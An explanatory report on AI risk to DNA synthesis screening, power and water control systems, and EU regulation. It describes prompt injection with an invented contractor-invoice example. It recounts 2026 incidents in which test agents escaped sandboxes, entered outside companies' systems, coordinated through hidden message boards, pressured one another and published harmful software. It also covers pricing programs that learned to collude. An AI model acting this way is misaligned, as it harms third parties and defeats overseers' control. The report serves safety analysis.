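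The policy extends to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This matters particularly in automated laboratories, where a supplier's staff would otherwise not see what an AI had instructed the machine to make. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that such machines need built-in, tamper-resistant screening, secure user authorisation and regular software updates.

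The policy does not cover laboratories and companies that use only private money. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but they are not required to. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out its duties. Drew Endy of Stanford University still considers the change from voluntary to verified screening a real advance, according to a Chinese account of reporting by *Science* (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says screening is only one of many measures and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural outbreak.

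Congress could close the gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)), and the House has its own bill. The signatories of a June open letter calling for mandatory screening included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since it would also bind their cheaper competitors.

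The European Commission's proposal would set common duties to screen and report, and create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models in biology (White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*). The Commission says the proposal is needed because national rules on the products it covers differ or do not exist (text from the Council of the EU).

British ministers are considering an amendment to existing law that would require DNA suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities (The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026)). A British law alone would achieve little, because laboratories can order DNA from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have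 to meet the American standard to sell to American customers.

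## AI agents on open networks and in industrial control

How hard an AI system's behaviour is to predict depends largely on what the system can read and what it can act on. A DNA supplier knows which requests it has to judge, but an AI agent on an open network can receive text from almost anyone and may be able to act on computers its operator doesn't know about. Most of the AI in power and water systems is far more confined.

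### From a demand forecast to an agent

Electricity supply has to match demand from minute to minute, so grid operators forecast demand, often with a trained model. Suppose a model takes in the weather forecast, the date and recent consumption every hour and returns one number. Engineers can list its inputs, reject any output outside a plausible range, and soon check each of its 8,760 forecasts a year against meter readings. The model may still fail in an unprecedented heatwave. In *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column for HSToday, Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University warns that software that also routes the power might respond to such conditions by cutting off a region. But a model that only forecasts can at worst give a wrong number, and grid operators keep reserve power to cover such errors.

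Suppose the water company gradually gives its maintenance agent more access, starting by letting it read emails and web pages. Strangers write many of these and may write different things next month, so old messages are a poor sample of future ones.

Some of that text may be hostile. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, hoping an AI will follow them. A contractor's report might include a line telling any AI reader to approve the contractor's invoices. The company therefore has to predict how the agent will respond to the worst text anyone might send, as well as to typical text. Models are getting better at resisting these attacks, though not in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5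 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Next, the company gives the agent credentials, such as a password for the scheduling system. If that system stores keys to five others, and each of those stores keys to five more, the agent is within two steps of 31 systems. The company may not know this, because few organisations keep a complete list of where their keys are.

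The company also lets the agent run programs, so it can no longer list what the agent might do. An agent with only ten choices at each step could take 10^20 paths through a 20-step task.

Finally, the agent begins to deal with other agents, some working for suppliers and some perhaps for criminals. These agents may change their behaviour in response to its actions, so last month's tests may no longer reflect how they behave now.

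All of these changes could happen without affecting how well the agent sorts maintenance requests, so a test of that job could give the same score before and after them.

### How office networks reach pumps and power lines

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels. The uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

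| Level | Equipment | Present or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers that run one process | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising a process | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems for a whole site, including the database of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
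| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for planning, analysis and security |

Office staff need plant data for billing and planning, so readings travel up through the levels. Suppliers may also log in from outside to maintain their machines. A well-designed network has a buffer zone between office and plant, where each side can leave data for the other without connecting to it directly. But any connection that carries commands or logins down to the plant gives someone in the office a possible route to the pumps.

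In December 2015, hackers moved from the office networks of Ukrainian electricity distributors into their control systems and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. An attack can also halt operations without reaching the control systems. When criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the American company shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution.

CISA reports that predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while language models are usually used in the office, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This arrangement keeps the least predictable AI furthest from the machinery. It may not last, because manufacturers now build AI into industrial devices, and some of these features need an internet connection. A utility that replaces an old controller could therefore add both AI and a new outside connection to its plant.

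Predictive maintenance is one use of AI with a track record. Suppose a company has 50 generators that each fail about once in ten years, and a model that checks each one monthly, catches every failure and gives a false alarm in 2% of checks. In a year it would give about five true alarms and 12 false ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be real. The company could measure that proportion within a few years because breakdowns are common enough to count, whereas missile attacks are too rare for anyone to measure it for a model that warns of them.

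### The 2025 guidance

The nine agencies, from seven countries, published their non-binding guidance on 3 December 2025. They ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They advise operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job.

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. When AI does change control settings, operators should add safety thresholds or readings from other sensors that prompt a person to intervene.

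Several of the recommended measures work even if nobody can predict what the AI will do. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI but gives it no standing access back in. This one-way link blocks bad commands from the AI, whatever their cause, but an engineer may still believe a false warning and shut down a healthy pump by hand. Operators should also be able to switch the AI off and return to ordinary automation or manual control. This only works if staff can still run the plant, so the agencies recommend training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses.

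Other recommendations assume more knowledge than operators may have. The agencies consider it vital to understand the states in which an AI can fail to give reliable results, but these are hard to identify in advance. They hope that tools for explaining AI decisions will help, but call it an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial plants. Having a person in the loop may also offer little protection, since the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them when an AI directly influences control.

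### Agents that left their tests

Developers test how well their models can hack to learn which safeguards a release needs. Typically, an agent has to break into practice computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It is supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent it from affecting anything else. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in such tests had entered other organisations' systems.

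| When | Models | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's data | One run |
| From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Entered the systems of three organisations | Six of 141,006 runs reviewed |
| May to July | OpenAI research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Entered OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face | Many agents over several weeks |
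| July | Claude Mythos 5, tested by AISI | Took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations | Nine of 43 runs |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 12 May, an agent that should have been working alone left a note for others on a shared internal system. Another agent reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. Their repairs accidentally deleted the agents' message board, but the agents had built a new one by 8 July. Over the next few days, the agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access.

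The agents were mostly looking for answers to their test. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the hidden data, but some had read a public description of the test, concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the data, and shared this on the message board. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not improve their scores. A forecaster who knew how OpenAI marked the test might have expected them to stop.

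The agents also influenced one another. One paused after recognising that it should not interfere with a real company's systems, but carried on when another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Testing a single agent would not have shown how agents pressure or resist one another.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which the company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access on. Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but continued. Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded it within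 about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, then recognised that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that the runs were not a controlled comparison. The fourth case, which the company found later, does not fit a simple trend either. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6, which is older than all three, accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in the test software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also explored and entered another organisation's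 machine. Although OpenAI's agents rarely tried to give up, in both cases the intrusion followed an impossible task with no working way to quit, which testers can look for in advance.

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That is fair for the first steps, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after it knew the information was false. Anthropic itself judges that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed.

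In another case, agents escaped notice without breaking into anything important. Muncaster reports that agents turned a little-known German wiki into a message board during a web research task, and that independent researchers found about 18,000 posts there. The agents identified themselves in the posts as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident.

### What the rates can and cannot forecast

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4% chance of including one of the six. Even the full review, which used AI agents to search the transcripts, missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as serious as these four.

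The rate in AISI's test was about 21%, some 5,000 times as high. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had enabled internet access, as it did for all such tests at the time. In most of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, the agent probably never had a way to reach the internet. The two figures therefore mainly reflect how much opportunity the agents had, and neither is a fixed property of a model.

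The software around a model also affects how it behaves. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its latest monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face if it had been running. These results are reasons to expect far fewer such incidents from ordinary products. They are less reassuring about people who run a similarly capable model without any of these protections, and OpenAI expects open models to reach that level soon.

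Newer models also do better in some tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave the sandbox in controlled testing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) gives Anthropic's figures. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

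The 3.1% figure is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it is still about one scenario in 32. It isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in real use. The scenarios offered an unusually easy way out, which would make the figure too high, but the model often suspected it was being tested, which could make it too low.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

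### Accidents and attacks

When a person uses an agent to attack a company, somebody has chosen the target, so defenders can ask who would want to attack them and why. That question would not have helped the organisations in these incidents. One happened to share a name with an invented company. Another was a security firm that Mythos 5 did not know existed, whose software scanner automatically installed what the model had published. A small water company with nothing worth stealing might be an unlikely target for criminals, but an agent could still reach it by mistake.

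A developer that discovers an accident can stop the run and warn the victims, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but an attacker will keep going and may try another model if the first one refuses. Tests of a model's ordinary conduct therefore help to forecast accidents but are of little use for forecasting attacks, which depend on what the model can do and what people want from it. Prompt injection falls between accidents and attacks, because the attacker exploits an agent that someone else is running in good faith.

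Many of the pump owner's protections, such as a one-way link or a mechanical relief valve, work the same way whether a command comes from a criminal, a confused agent or a tired engineer. But owners can't count on noticing an intruder. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had detected its models.

### The outages of November 2026

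It can be hard to tell afterwards whether AI caused a failure. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After that summer's disclosures, people wondered whether AI was involved. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, November 2026).

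Five large outages in a week could be chance, depending on how common such outages are. If they happen independently, once a week on average, any particular calendar week has about a 1 in 270 chance of five or more, but about one year in six would include such a week. If they average one a fortnight, fewer than one year in 100 would. There is no agreed count of "large" outages, and journalists report them more eagerly once a few have made the news.

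AI was indirectly connected to the National Security Agency's outage. AI has been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations have been hurrying to repair them before attackers can exploit them. A hasty repair can bring a system down, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching. If many organisations patch in a hurry, outages become more frequent everywhere, even if no outage causes another. A forecaster who studied only how AI agents behave would not have predicted this effect, because it came from people's response to what AI had found.

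CISA recommends logging an AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell who did what. Two organisations failed to notice real intrusions by AI, which is a reason to keep looking when no evidence turns up at first, but those failures don't show that AI caused the November outages.

### Many agents at once

In a hypothetical region, demand for electricity is 6,000 megawatts in the evening and falls to its lowest, 5,000, at 3 a.m., when power is cheapest. A company tests an agent that charges a home battery at the cheapest hour. The battery draws 5 kilowatts, which saves the household money and has no noticeable effect on the grid. The company then sells the agent to 300,000 households. If all their batteries charge at 3 a.m., they raise demand at that hour to 6,500 megawatts, above the evening peak. If the agents then all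 move to whichever hour was cheapest the day before, the new peak moves with them, even though each agent is still doing what it did in the test.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) generalise this point in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. In the usual mathematical description of an AI's task, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the AI takes action a. Developers train and test the AI as if P were fixed. Once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other programs respond to its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. P then depends on that policy, so the AI's performance in a fixed test can differ systematically from its performance in the world. They add that the effect may be small for a weak system, but a capable system that exploits a pattern aggressively gives others a stronger reason to change that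 pattern.

Trivedi and colleagues cite a pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020). Simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market and could communicate only through those prices. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and testing one program against a fixed-price competitor could not have revealed the collusion. Trivedi and colleagues also cite the Flash Crash. The message board at OpenAI is a more recent case of agents changing one another's behaviour.

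These examples show that testing one agent is not enough, but the behaviour of a group can sometimes be predicted. In the battery example, a grid engineer who knew how many batteries the company had sold could have foreseen the new peak with one multiplication. Xu and colleagues describe a similar effect in traffic, Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver takes the route that looks fastest. Planners who understand the mechanism can work out which road to close. Trivedi and colleagues describe such adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", and expect conventional methods to remain effective in narrow domains.

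People already run markets and the internet without predicting what every participant will do. In October 1986, congestion cut the speed of one internet link in California from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Engineers responded by changing the software so that each computer slowed down when its data failed to arrive, which didn't require forecasting everybody's traffic. Versions of this rule still keep the internet working. Power grids have changed in a similar way. Xu and colleagues report that designers have moved from adding spare components towards making the whole network resilient, for example with backup power for the most connected substations, and that this has made blackouts less frequent. Bailey thinks perfect control is impossible, so he likewise wants infrastructure that limits the damage and recovers quickly when AI makes mistakes.

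The reply is strong where people can learn from mild failures, as the internet's engineers did when they wrote their rule after the collapse, but weaker where a first failure could flood a town. Such rules also work only if nearly everyone follows them and they change as fast as the participants do. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI's policy in days, while laws and working habits take months or years to change. The agents at OpenAI also adapted quickly, replacing their message board within days of losing it.

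Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI against counterparts that adapt. An operator could run a hundred copies of its agent in a simulated network, alongside agents from other companies. This would probably reveal crude problems such as the batteries' new peak, but it would leave out any agent that nobody has built yet.

### The European response and the rules for infrastructure

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models and for the use of AI in infrastructure. The 2026 incidents fall under the rules for developers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission had taken its first steps towards enforcement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg,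 reported that as of 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for developers since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so it may not cover the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Lawyers have disputed that the Act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If they are right, the Act would apply in full only after a model is released, but these models caused damage before release.

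The EU AI Act's duties for infrastructure cover AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's preamble is a system that monitors water pressure. The supplier must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the AI seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must notify the authorities within two days of learning about it.

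These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Many utilities will still have duties under European cybersecurity law during the delay, but developers will probably release several generations of models in those 16 months.

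The definition of a safety component may matter more than the delay, because it depends on what the AI is for. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst is a safety component, but an agent that sorts office maintenance requests probably is not, even if a password someone forgot to remove would give it access to the pumps.
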